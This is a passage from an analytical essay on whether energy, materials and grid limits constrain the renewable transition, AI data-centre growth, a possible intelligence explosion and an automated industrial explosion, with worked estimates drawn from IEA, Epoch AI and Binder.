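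The requirements in the climate models are much higher. Sgouridis and colleagues found in 2016 that installations would have to peak at between 6.6 and 10.4 TW a year, 8 to 13 times the 2025 rate. In their main example, 10.8 billion people each get a net 2,000 watts, a total of 21.6 TW, which is more than the world uses now. If the average output of solar and wind farms is a fifth of their capacity, supplying that much power would take 108 TW of capacity, and replacing it every 30 years would take 3.6 TW a year even without growth. Sgouridis and colleagues assume that the extra energy for storage and infrastructure cancels the savings from electrification. If electrification instead halved the energy people needed, the required building rate would also fall by about half.

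Annual renewable installations grew about 17% a year, from about 0.12 TW in 2013 to 0.8 TW in 2025. At that pace they would reach 6.6 TW in about 2039, far too late for the climate targets in the model but only about five years after the peak in oil output that GlobalShift projects. However, the IEA expects solar output to grow by about 600 TWh in each of 2026 and 2027, the same as in 2025. If annual additions stay flat, solar power will keep replacing fuel but will not approach the rates in these models. Sgouridis and colleagues note that forecasters have consistently underestimated renewables, so the pause may be brief.

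### Can electricity make steel, cement and chemicals?

Murphy argues in *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* that electricity is poorly suited to industrial heat. He writes that an electric coil hot enough to melt steel would itself melt, whereas burning coal destroys only the fuel. He also points out that manufacturers have so far made every solar panel and wind turbine mostly with energy from fossil fuels, but this doesn't show that future factories must run on them.

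The argument about heat is too broad. Steelmakers already melt scrap in electric arc furnaces, which use graphite electrodes and hold 100 tonnes or more. Aluminium producers have used electricity to extract metal from its ore for over a century. Steel made from ore is harder to electrify, because coal supplies both the heat and the carbon that removes oxygen from the ore. Daehn and colleagues describe several ways to remove the oxygen with electricity. One company is building a pilot plant that dissolves the ore in molten oxides, and another method has produced iron using 2,600 kWh per tonne, close to the physical minimum.

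The world makes nearly 2 billion tonnes of steel a year. At 2,600 kWh per tonne, making all the iron for it would take 5,200 TWh, or 18% of the world's electricity in 2025. At the present pace, solar power would need almost nine years to supply that much extra. Recycling more scrap would reduce the electricity needed. Daehn and colleagues cite a study that found steelmakers could meet only 58–65% of expected demand with limited low-carbon electricity and carbon capture.

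That shortfall is based on strict limits on carbon emissions. Electric cement kilns are still at an early stage, but if oil became scarce while coal remained available, cement makers could keep burning coal in their kilns and steelmakers could keep running blast furnaces. Depletion is therefore a slower threat to steel and cement than to transport, although continued coal use would worsen climate change.

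Chemical companies use oil and gas as raw materials as well as fuel. For ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertiliser, they can get hydrogen from water instead of natural gas. This takes about 10 MWh of electricity per tonne of ammonia, or nearly 2,000 TWh a year for all the ammonia the world produces. Plastics also need carbon, which could come from plants, recycled plastic or captured carbon dioxide. All of these routes are possible, but most cost more than using oil and gas.

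### What will move lorries, ships and aircraft?

Murphy adds that solar panels cannot directly replace oil, the fuel he expects to run short first, because most vehicles can't use electricity. So a country has to spend energy on building new vehicles as well as new power plants.

The supply of electric vehicles limits the replacement of oil more than the supply of electricity does. GlobalShift projects that the energy in world oil output will fall by 1.6%, or about 3 EJ, each year after output peaks. Electric cars could do the same driving with about 0.8 EJ of electricity, a little over a third of what solar power added in 2025. But saving 3 EJ means burning about 87 billion fewer litres of petrol. If an average car burns 1,200 litres a year, drivers would have to replace 73 million petrol cars with electric ones every year. Car makers sold just over 20 million electric cars in 2025, about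 a quarter of all new cars. To offset the decline with cars alone, nearly every new car would have to be electric.

Electric lorries would make fossil fuels easier to replace, since a long-distance lorry can burn as much fuel as 20 or more cars. They need large batteries and very powerful chargers, so they suit fixed routes and regional deliveries first. Railways can carry some of the remaining freight. Mining trucks and tractors also come in electric versions, but they often work far from a strong grid connection.

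Ships and aircraft on long routes are harder to electrify because batteries are heavy. Sgouridis and colleagues point out that airlines could use synthetic fuel made with electricity, but that making it wastes a lot of energy. Aircraft burn roughly 7 million barrels of oil a day. If half the electricity were lost in making synthetic fuel, replacing all of that oil would take over 8,000 TWh a year, more than a quarter of the world's present electricity supply.

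Airlines don't have to switch from oil soon. Road transport uses about 45% of the world's oil and aircraft about 7%, so replacing most road fuel would leave enough for aviation for decades, even if production falls. Fuel for aircraft and ships might become expensive, but companies that ship computer chips and solar panels could afford it more easily than tourists.

### Can the grid keep up?

Solar farms in the same area generate most at the same time of day. As their number grows, the grid needs more storage or more lines to places that can use the power. Negative prices and large gaps between midday and evening prices are signs that it has too little of both. According to the IEA, wholesale prices in California and South Australia were below zero for around 20% of hours in the first half of 2026. In Spain, the share rose from 10% to 17% in a year. During the European heatwaves in June, electricity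 in several markets cost $600 more per megawatt-hour in the evening than at midday.

Battery owners can profit from such differences, and the rapid growth of battery capacity suggests that many do. Prices can also improve within a year. In Sweden and Finland, the share of hours with negative prices fell from around 6% to 2% as producers and consumers became more flexible. In Australia, strong renewable output and new batteries helped lower average wholesale prices by about 45%.

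Even with batteries to store it, power from a windy coast needs transmission lines to reach a distant city, and new lines often take longer to approve and build than solar farms. If grid companies build them too slowly, investors will build fewer solar and wind farms because they can't sell all the output. Such delays could plausibly make the transition take decades, but they come from problems with planning, permits and equipment and don't depend on the energy return.

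### Are there enough metals?

Simon Michaux, who wrote the Geological Survey of Finland report that Biteau cites, concluded that known mineral reserves are too small for even one generation of electric vehicles together with the batteries for a renewable grid. He also argues that the available energy will limit mining, because companies must crush more rock as ores get poorer.

Michaux's result depends heavily on how much storage the grid needs. He assumed a buffer of about four weeks, which would require 2,200 TWh of batteries at the world's present electricity use. At about 0.1 kg of lithium per kilowatt-hour, those batteries would contain 220 million tonnes of lithium, several times known reserves. A buffer of 36 hours, at the low end of the estimates that Ahmed cites, would take only about 12 million tonnes. Michaux is right that lithium batteries cannot cover gaps of several weeks, but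 grid operators have other options, such as hydrogen and hydroelectric dams.

Reserves are also a poor measure of how much metal exists. They include only deposits that companies know about and can mine profitably at current prices, so exploration, higher prices and better methods can increase them. Lithium reserves have roughly doubled in the past decade. Larger reserves would help little if demand grew exponentially forever, but an energy system of fixed size needs new metal mainly while companies are building it. Afterwards, they can recycle some, but never all, of the metal in old equipment.

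Daehn and colleagues reviewed recent studies of the metals needed for an energy transition and found an emerging consensus that there are no firm material limits. They also calculated the demand for bulk materials in the IEA's net-zero emissions scenario, in which solar capacity grows about 20-fold by 2050 and wind capacity 9-fold. If technology does not improve, companies would have to mine as much as 5.5 billion tonnes of copper ore a year for electricity infrastructure in the 2040s. For comparison, the world now extracts 15 billion tonnes of fossil fuels a year.

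These tonnages show that the mining is physically possible, but they understate the problem with copper. Daehn and colleagues expect ore to contain only 0.2–0.4% copper by 2050. At that grade, 5.5 billion tonnes of ore would contain 11 to 22 million tonnes of copper, compared with world production of about 23 million tonnes today. Copper production might have to rise by half or even double, unless manufacturers use aluminium instead or need less metal for each panel and cable. A new mine can take 7 to 15 years to start production, so a shortage could last a long time even if there is plenty of copper in the ground.

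Energy is less likely to limit mining. Daehn and colleagues estimate that building the new infrastructure, including making the metals, will take up to 22 EJ a year, about 4% of the world's energy use. Supplying fossil fuels now takes roughly 38 EJ a year. The transition would require energy for both at first, but supplying fossil fuels would take less as people used less coal, oil and gas. Biteau's loop between scarce energy and scarce metal could stop the transition only if the energy needed for mining rose several times faster than Daehn and colleagues expect, or if governments let other users outbid the mines and factories for energy.

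## How much energy does advanced AI need?

Data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI and most other online services, used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 GW, the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) puts world electricity generation in 2025 at 32,402 TWh, so data centres used 1.5% of it. They used only 0.3% of the world's energy, or about 0.8% if we count the fuel that would be needed to generate all their electricity in power stations with 40% efficiency.

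Much of this electricity is not used for AI. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that data centres built for AI will use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025, or an average of 17 GW.

In the Stated Policies Scenario of its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA projects that all data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030 (an average of 114 GW), with AI responsible for about 75% of the increase (Asianet Newsable, 2026). That increase, about 515 TWh over five years, is less than the 600 TWh that solar panels added to the world's annual electricity supply in 2025 alone.

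AI could also raise energy use indirectly, by making people richer. The IEA estimates that an economic boost from AI would raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. The effect is small because most of the extra output would come from rich countries' service industries, and services use little energy. This estimate is based on ordinary productivity gains, so it does not cover an intelligence explosion.

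### What limits the largest sites?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the power capacity of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has about 824 MW. These estimates cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20–40% at peak. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

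The IEA tracks 93 AI sites whose combined capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026. That capacity would reach about 50 GW if the owners finished all the sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026).

Developers would build faster if they could get the equipment and the connections. The IEA gives these waiting times:

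| What developers wait for | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| New chip factory | About 2 years |

Memory is the tightest limit on chip supply. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Until then, memory makers can supply enough for at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year.

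Grid queues are a problem, but they overstate future demand. By January 2026, large projects in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 GW, although the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built. Some developers avoid the queue by building gas-fired power stations on site, but they need 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand to keep the supply reliable, and they face the same wait for turbines as other buyers.

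None of these delays comes from a shortage of net energy. Turbines take five years because factories cannot keep up with orders, which rose by 70% in 2025.

If energy became scarce, AI companies could outbid most other users. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, mostly for chips and other equipment. If the equipment lasts five years and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt continuously for that time costs about $3,500, less than a tenth of the cost of building it. Tripling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only about 14%, whereas an aluminium smelter would close long before the price rose that far.

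Energy problems could still affect AI indirectly by disrupting the supply of helium, which chip factories need for cooling. Gas companies obtain helium as a by-product of natural gas. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the Iran war, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea bought more than half of theirs from the Gulf. The IEA reports that they have since relied on stocks and other suppliers. A lasting decline in gas production would also reduce the helium supply, though factories can recycle much of what they use.

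The other route is investment, as Biteau suspected. The largest technology companies and their newer rivals plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025, mostly on data centres. This will absorb almost all the cash their businesses generate, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders. Investors had already become more cautious by late 2025 because they doubted that AI would earn enough. A deep recession caused by an oil shock could stop construction even if electricity were plentiful, though it would not shut down data centres that companies had already paid for.

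### Why does AI use more energy as it becomes more efficient?

The energy AI needs to achieve a given result is falling quickly. Newer accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, do more calculations per unit of energy, and better algorithms need fewer calculations.

The energy efficiency of leading accelerators has improved by roughly 30–40% a year over the past decade, according to the IEA, so the energy per calculation halves every two to two and a half years. Progress is gradually slowing as transistors become harder to shrink. Moving data between chips and memory also takes a growing share of the energy, and faster arithmetic does not reduce the energy needed to move data.

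Algorithms have improved faster than chips. The IEA cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Together with better chips, this would cut the energy needed for the same performance by a factor of almost 4 a year.

For individual tasks, the IEA reports an even faster improvement, at least tenfold a year recently. The figure includes savings from how companies run their models, such as processing many users' requests together and using less precise numbers than in training. Some of these savings are possible only once, so the tenfold pace will be hard to sustain.

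Total electricity use by data centres built for AI nevertheless rose by 50% from 2024 to 2025. If the energy needed for a fixed task really fell to a tenth over the same year, these data centres did the equivalent of 15 times as many such tasks in 2025 as in 2024.

Part of the reason is that more people use AI. The big providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier. The tasks have also changed. In an IEA comparison of the electricity that accelerators use per request to a medium-sized open model, a short text answer takes 0.05 watt-hours (Wh), while an answer that follows a long chain of reasoning takes 7.6 Wh, about 150 times as much. An agent, which carries out a task in several steps by itself, takes about 50 Wh with reasoning switched on. Agents can also run day and night without anyone waiting for an answer, so human attention no longer limits how much computing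 people can use.

Efficiency caused only part of this growth, so the rebound is smaller than the apparent figure of more than 100%. Many people started using AI because it could do new things, and would have done so at the old cost.

Rising demand is therefore a poor guide to how much energy AI needs. If developers could not get more electricity, they would have to ration what they had, but the AI they could run on it would keep improving. Similarly, *Energy requirements of the singularity* notes that the total capacity and efficiency of ordinary computing once grew at about the same pace, so energy use hardly changed.

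### Would a superintelligence need more power than the world has?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that superintelligence is highly unlikely on present types of computer because it would take too much energy. An earlier version of the paper, Stiefel and Coggan, in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and argued that this limit will prevent it. They estimate the power with the equation

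*E*ₐ = *E*_b × *f* × *G* × *s*.

*E*ₐ is the power that the superintelligence needs, and *E*_b is the power of a human brain, which the paper puts at 12 watts. *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the superintelligence has to match, and *s* is the factor by which it has to surpass them. The paper sets *s* at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

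The result depends mostly on *f*, which Stiefel and Coggan take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kW to simulate 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many, so by simple scaling, simulating one would take 2.7 GW. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply by that too and arrive at an *f* of 2.7 × 10¹³.

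With this value, a superintelligence would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts to surpass one person, more than 50 times humanity's total power use. It would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or 2% of the Sun's output, to surpass all eight billion people together.

Stiefel and Coggan divide 2.7 GW by 12 watts and get 9 × 10⁸. The correct result is 2.25 × 10⁸, so their *f* is four times too high. This error barely affects their argument, which is about a factor of trillions. A much more important question is whether simulating brain cells is a valid way to measure the energy that intelligence needs.

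We probably can't estimate how much energy advanced AI needs from the energy used to simulate a brain. The simulation tracks electrical and chemical processes inside each cell, many of which a computer may not need to solve the same problem. Similarly, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would take far more energy than the calculator uses, so it would be a poor way to estimate the energy needed to add two numbers. Stiefel and Coggan compare an ox with a car, which must do the same work to pull a cart the same distance. Applied to that example, their method would estimate the car's fuel use from the energy needed to simulate the ox's muscles.

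They anticipate this objection and reply that a machine as intelligent as a person has to do as much computation as a brain, whatever form it takes. They concede that copying the brain's function without its biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but say this would not solve the problem. Once the slip is corrected, however, that saving reduces the power needed to surpass one person to 243 GW, about a fifth of American generating capacity. The next table shows how the answer changes with *f*.

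| *f* | To surpass one person | To surpass everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10¹³ (as published) | 970 TW | 7.8 × 10¹² TW |
| 6.75 × 10¹² (slip corrected) | 243 TW | 1.9 × 10¹² TW |
| 6.75 × 10⁹ (less biological detail) | 243 GW | 1.9 × 10⁹ TW |
| 1,000,000 | 36 MW | 288,000 TW |
| 1,000 | 36 kW | 288 TW |
| 1 (as efficient as a brain) | 36 W | 288 GW |

Existing AI provides a rough check on *f* for some kinds of work. A brain running at 12 watts uses 0.05 Wh in 15 seconds, so the medium-sized model uses less energy to write a short answer than a person who needs a minute. The agent's 50 Wh would run a brain for about four hours. If a person needed half an hour for the same task, *f* would be about 8. Including cooling and the rest of the server would raise *f* somewhat, but not by a factor of a trillion.

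Stiefel and Coggan reject such comparisons because they regard writing text as a limited skill that proves nothing about human-level intelligence. They have a point about physical work, noting that even building a footpath takes planning and skilled use of tools that no AI system could match in 2023. A low *f* for office tasks does not prove that *f* is low for everything people do. But an AI that improves AI mostly needs to write code, design experiments and interpret results, which are closer to the tasks where *f* is already low.

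The choice of *G* also makes the task look harder, because a system could transform technology without matching all eight billion people. Only a small fraction of them do research. With ten million researchers and an *f* of 100, the equation gives 36 GW, roughly twice the average power use of AI data centres in 2025.

### What do the brain and the laws of physics allow?

The human brain shows that very little power can support general intelligence. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts, less than a millionth of what the largest supercomputer uses. The computing equipment at New Carlisle alone draws a little more than 1 GW, enough to power 50 million brains. All eight billion human brains together use about 160 GW, less than 1.5 times what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030.

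Learning does not have to take much energy either. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 4.4 megawatt-hours in its first 25 years, which a 1 GW data centre uses in 16 seconds. The comparison favours the brain because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped it. A person also uses far more energy than their brain does, and an average American accounts for about 8,600 watts of primary energy. An AI that did one American's work on that much power would add as much to energy demand as one more resident.

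The brain shows that intelligence does not inherently need gigawatts of power. But engineers may not be able to match the brain's efficiency with silicon. Stiefel and Coggan suspect that would take computers made of organic molecules.

Thermodynamics sets a lower limit on the energy used by conventional computing. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A leading accelerator does roughly 2 trillion 16-bit calculations per joule, so each takes about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 170 million times the limit for one bit.

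The real gap is smaller, because a calculation passes through many logic gates and erases many bits. If it erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 170,000 times the minimum. At an improvement of 35% a year, closing that gap would take 40 years. Reliable chips will probably have to stay well above the limit, since signals near it would disappear in random thermal noise. *Energy requirements of the singularity* projected that computers would reach the limit around 2048, but it assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years, which is faster than accelerators have improved.

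Reversible computing could in principle go below Landauer's limit by never erasing information. A reversible computer would still have to erase errors and prepare fresh memory, and Stiefel and Coggan doubt that it could run fast enough to be useful. Present chips are so far from the limit that an intelligence explosion would not need reversible computing.

### Could an intelligence explosion run on existing computers?

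The software running on installed chips becomes more efficient even though the chips themselves do not. If the computation needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, the same data centres can do 2.8 times as much useful AI work each year as the year before, with no more electricity. Human researchers were mostly responsible for that pace, whereas in an intelligence explosion each gain would also provide more or better AI researchers.

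If each AI researcher needed a whole server drawing 10 kW, the 17 GW that AI data centres used on average in 2025 would run 1.7 million AI researchers. After three doublings of software efficiency, the same power would run almost 14 million. Companies could also move computers from serving customers to research. The IEA finds that running AI models for users now takes more energy than training them, so this shift could multiply the computing power available for research, though only once.

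Better software does not guarantee an explosion, because ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the speed of research. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, done at twice the speed, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. Successive doublings therefore get faster if *r* is above 1 and slower if *r* is below 1.

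Those who think software gains are enough believe that *r* is above 1 and that software still has plenty of room to improve. The brain is good evidence for the second claim. A 1 GW site running for three months uses 500,000 times as much energy as a person's brain does in 25 years, and better chips seem unlikely to account for all of that difference.

The opposing argument is that research requires experiments as well as thinking. Developers have to test new algorithms by training models, and some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. A million extra researchers would mostly wait for the same computers. To account for this limit, let *a* be the percentage by which research speeds up when AI researchers do 1% more work on the same experimental hardware. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *a* × *r*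 is above 1.

The table gives the time for ten doublings of software efficiency, about a thousandfold improvement, if the first takes eight months.

| *r* | *a* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 21% shorter | 3 years |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 12% longer | 12 years |
| 0.7 | 1 | 35% longer | 36 years |

The cost-share rule from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a first guess for *a*. If a company spends half its research budget on researchers and half on computing for experiments, *a* is about 0.5. As with energy in the wider economy, the rule works for small changes but can fail for large ones. If researchers cannot easily replace experiments, computing increasingly limits progress as the number of AI researchers grows. For example, if half of a project's time goes to thinking and half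 to waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed.

Better algorithms loosen this limit by letting developers train a test model of a given quality on fewer chips. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully. But if each new generation needs tests on larger models, these savings may not offset the extra computing required.

The evidence available in 2026 does not settle whether *a* × *r* is above 1. Algorithms improved quickly, but developers were also rapidly hiring researchers and buying computers. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Nobody has observed how fast software improves when AI does the research and the number of computers stays fixed. The spending boom does not settle the question either, because companies need most of the new chips to serve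 customers, whether or not AI research could advance without more of them.

If an intelligence explosion needs more computing power, its energy use depends on how much more. Suppose AI data centres doubled their electricity use every year from 17 GW in 2025. They would use 544 GW by 2030, about 15% of the electricity the world generated in 2025. Building that much generating capacity would be very hard, given the waits for turbines and grid connections, but the demand would not exceed the available energy. By 2035 they would use 17 TW, almost as much as humanity now uses for everything, and AI could keep growing only if physical industry grew explosively too.

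Falling energy returns would matter most for a slow singularity. A singularity that took 36 years would have to keep its chip factories supplied through most of the decline that Biteau expects, because its servers would need replacing many times.

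## Could automated industry build its own energy supply?

If automated industry grew explosively, machines would have to build power plants as well as factories and more machines. The computer scientist Stuart Staniford gave an early argument that sunlight could power such an economy in *Robots vs Relocalists* (2010). He was answering the writer John Michael Greer, who held that once energy is scarce, it makes no sense to build and power machines for work that people can do equally well.

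Staniford imagined two societies with equal areas of land. In the first, vegetarian farmers live on what they grow. Crops turn about 1% of sunlight into food and muscles turn about 20% of food into work, so the farmers get 0.2% of the sunlight as work. The second society consists only of intelligent machines and their solar panels. The panels convert 10% of the sunlight, the grid loses 6.5% of the electricity, and the motors are 85% efficient, which leaves 8%. The machines therefore get 40 times as much work from the same area of land.

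Readers objected that Staniford had counted the energy for running the machines but not for making them. Replacing the panels would take only about 3% of their output if they produce the energy used to make them in one year and last 30. Robots, factories and power lines would take more, but even if all this upkeep used three-quarters of the electricity, the machines would still have ten times as much left as the farmers. Staniford pointed out that farmers have upkeep too, because they have to raise children and support the old.

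Sunlight could therefore sustain a large machine economy. How quickly a small one could grow is a separate question.

### How fast could the machines multiply?

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect industry to take off after an intelligence explosion. Industry would grow more slowly at first, because developers can copy a trained AI immediately but would need years to build millions of robots. In their scenario, AI first directs human workers, perhaps raising physical output tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, very small machines take over much of the construction.

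For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a first doubling time of about a year, although one passage in their appendix says "a few years". American manufacturers' yearly output, after subtracting what they buy from other firms, is worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, so they could reproduce both in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten this. But the calculation leaves out the power stations and mines that supply manufacturers, and these need a lot of capital relative to their output.

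They also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, until the number of robots doubles in days or weeks. Part of their evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But flies and rats eat food that plants have already made from sunlight, so a self-sufficient robot economy would also have to reproduce its equivalent of the plants.

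Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes the supplying industries. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he uses American government data on what about 400 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each needs. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that technology otherwise stays the same. For an economy with a single product, the fastest possible growth rate would be

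*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) ÷ *k*,

where *a* is the share of output used up in production, *d* is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and *k* is the equipment needed per unit of yearly output. If *a* is 0.4, *d* is 0.1 and *k* is 1, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in 1.4 years. Binder solves the equivalent equation for all the industries together, and finds that the fastest-growing economy would consist largely of machinery, metals and other heavy industry.

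| Binder's case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factories run every hour of the week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Factories run as in a national emergency | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Same, with part of the output going to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These figures allow for construction delays and for mining that needs twice as much equipment as today. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarizes them as a doubling time of roughly one year, or closer to two if the economy gives up fossil fuels.

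Even much slower growth would be extraordinary. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu define explosive growth as about ten times the usual rate in rich economies. At 20–30% a year, output would double in roughly three to four years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth by 2100 at about even, with low confidence. They also object that people who say physical limits would quickly stop this growth rarely calculate how much the limits would allow. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if machines did no research.

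*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a very preliminary paper, argues that "weak links" would restrain explosive growth. If production needs many different tasks, the ones that improve slowest hold back the rest. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That works for tasks that any worker can learn, but retraining people does not help if the missing input is a specialised machine.

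One commenter on Binder's first post thought that advanced chip factories, with their long supply chains, could be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are only a small share of the equipment, so the economy could build extra capacity to compensate for the delays. The data can't resolve this disagreement because they cover what a chip factory buys, not how quickly its suppliers could expand. Vasco Grilo argues more broadly in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

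### How does payback time limit growth?

The growth rate of solar panels cannot exceed one divided by their energy payback time, so their shortest possible doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) times the payback time. This is 8.3 months if the payback time is one year, and 1.8 years if the factories need fuel for heat and the payback time is 2.6 years.

The machinery that makes the panels lengthens the doubling time. In ordinary payback studies, a factory's own construction hardly matters, because researchers spread the energy over many years of production. In an economy that doubles every year, most factories are new and have made few panels, so each panel has to repay more of that energy. Suppose a factory must run for time *B* before it has processed as much energy as it took to build. If *T* is the panel's payback time without the factory, the growth limit satisfies

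*g* × *T* × (1 + *gB*) = 1.

If *T* is one year and *B* is six months, *g* is 0.73 and the doubling time rises from 8.3 months to 11.4. If all the energy also has to be spent three months before the panels start working, it rises to about 13 months. Six months is plausible for *B*. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder estimates 38 days for today's aluminium industry, 235 days for semiconductors and two years for trucking.

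The same post calculates the limits for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from today's kind of solar farm. The power industry takes 1.57 years to produce as much energy as was used to build it, so it needs at least 13 months to double. The economy as a whole needs at least 17 months, because it must also build more steel mills, machine tools and robots. Batteries would slow growth further. An economy that keeps using fossil fuels could double in about seven months, because wells and power stations draw on energy stored long ago and take only weeks to produce as much energy as was used to build them.

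Oil could support only the beginning of such growth. Binder estimates that building a second copy of the world's buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, out of about 1,500 billion still recoverable. An economy five times today's size would need more than all of it. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate. Falling energy returns would therefore not stop the first doubling, but industry would have to switch to another energy source soon afterwards.

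### Could machines build faster power plants?

Most of the material in a solar panel protects it for 25 years or more. Binder proposes a design that would have to last only one year, a plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre and contains two thin layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs light well but degrades easily. Including iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line, the system would take about 10 days to generate the energy used to make it. Counting the factories and delays, it could double in 16 days. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's, doubling would take about 32 days, not counting delays.

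Such a system would have an energy return of about 35, close to the 30 of a solar panel that lasts 30 years and takes one year to generate the energy used to make it. But the system could multiply 35 times faster, not counting factories, because the speed of an industrial explosion depends on how soon a source returns that energy.

The design exists only on paper, and Binder, who developed it with the help of an AI model, warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. Nobody makes the required panels on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. A system supplying 18 TW, about as much as humanity uses now, would contain 495 million tonnes of iron and 16 million tonnes of copper. The copper is about 70% of what the world's mines and smelters produce in a year, and because the equipment is disposable, the system would need that much again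 every year unless machines recycled nearly all of it. At around 100 TW, this version would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, although other designs might avoid caesium and seawater contains more iodine.

The calculation shows that a payback time shorter than one year is physically possible. The whole economy still might not double in weeks, because robots and chips are harder to make than plastic film, and Binder thinks they could be the tighter limit on growth.

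### Would automation make low energy returns acceptable?

Energy is a small part of what power plants cost today. Suppose a solar farm costs $700 per kilowatt, generates 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt, and takes one year to generate as much energy as was used to build it. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy is worth $75 per kilowatt, about a tenth of the price. Most of the rest goes to wages, profits and interest along the supply chain, and some goes to land and raw materials.

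If robots did the work and built more robots cheaply, much of that remaining cost could disappear. This weakens Biteau's argument that societies will run out of money to rebuild their energy systems. Cheap machines would also make some wasteful methods more practical, such as building far more solar farms than are needed in summer, turning surplus electricity into hydrogen or aircraft fuel, and mining poorer ores.

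Automation would not make low-return sources suitable for explosive growth. A plant that lasts 30 years and has an energy return of 5 takes six years to produce as much energy as was used to build it. Even if energy were the only constraint, a fleet of such plants would take at least about four years to double.

Rapid growth also favors energy projects that can be finished quickly. If builders put steel into a reactor that takes ten years to complete, they cannot use it for machines that would have doubled in number ten times by then, a thousandfold increase. An economy growing this fast would therefore avoid large dams and reactors unless it could build them much faster.

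### What can automation not change?

Ores would still get poorer. Companies now mine copper ore that averages about 0.5% copper. Binder estimates that the poorest ore in use would fall to 0.37% copper if the world doubled its stock of buildings and equipment, and to 0.15% if the stock grew tenfold. Below about 0.1%, the copper is held in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium, which is far more plentiful, could replace copper in most wiring.

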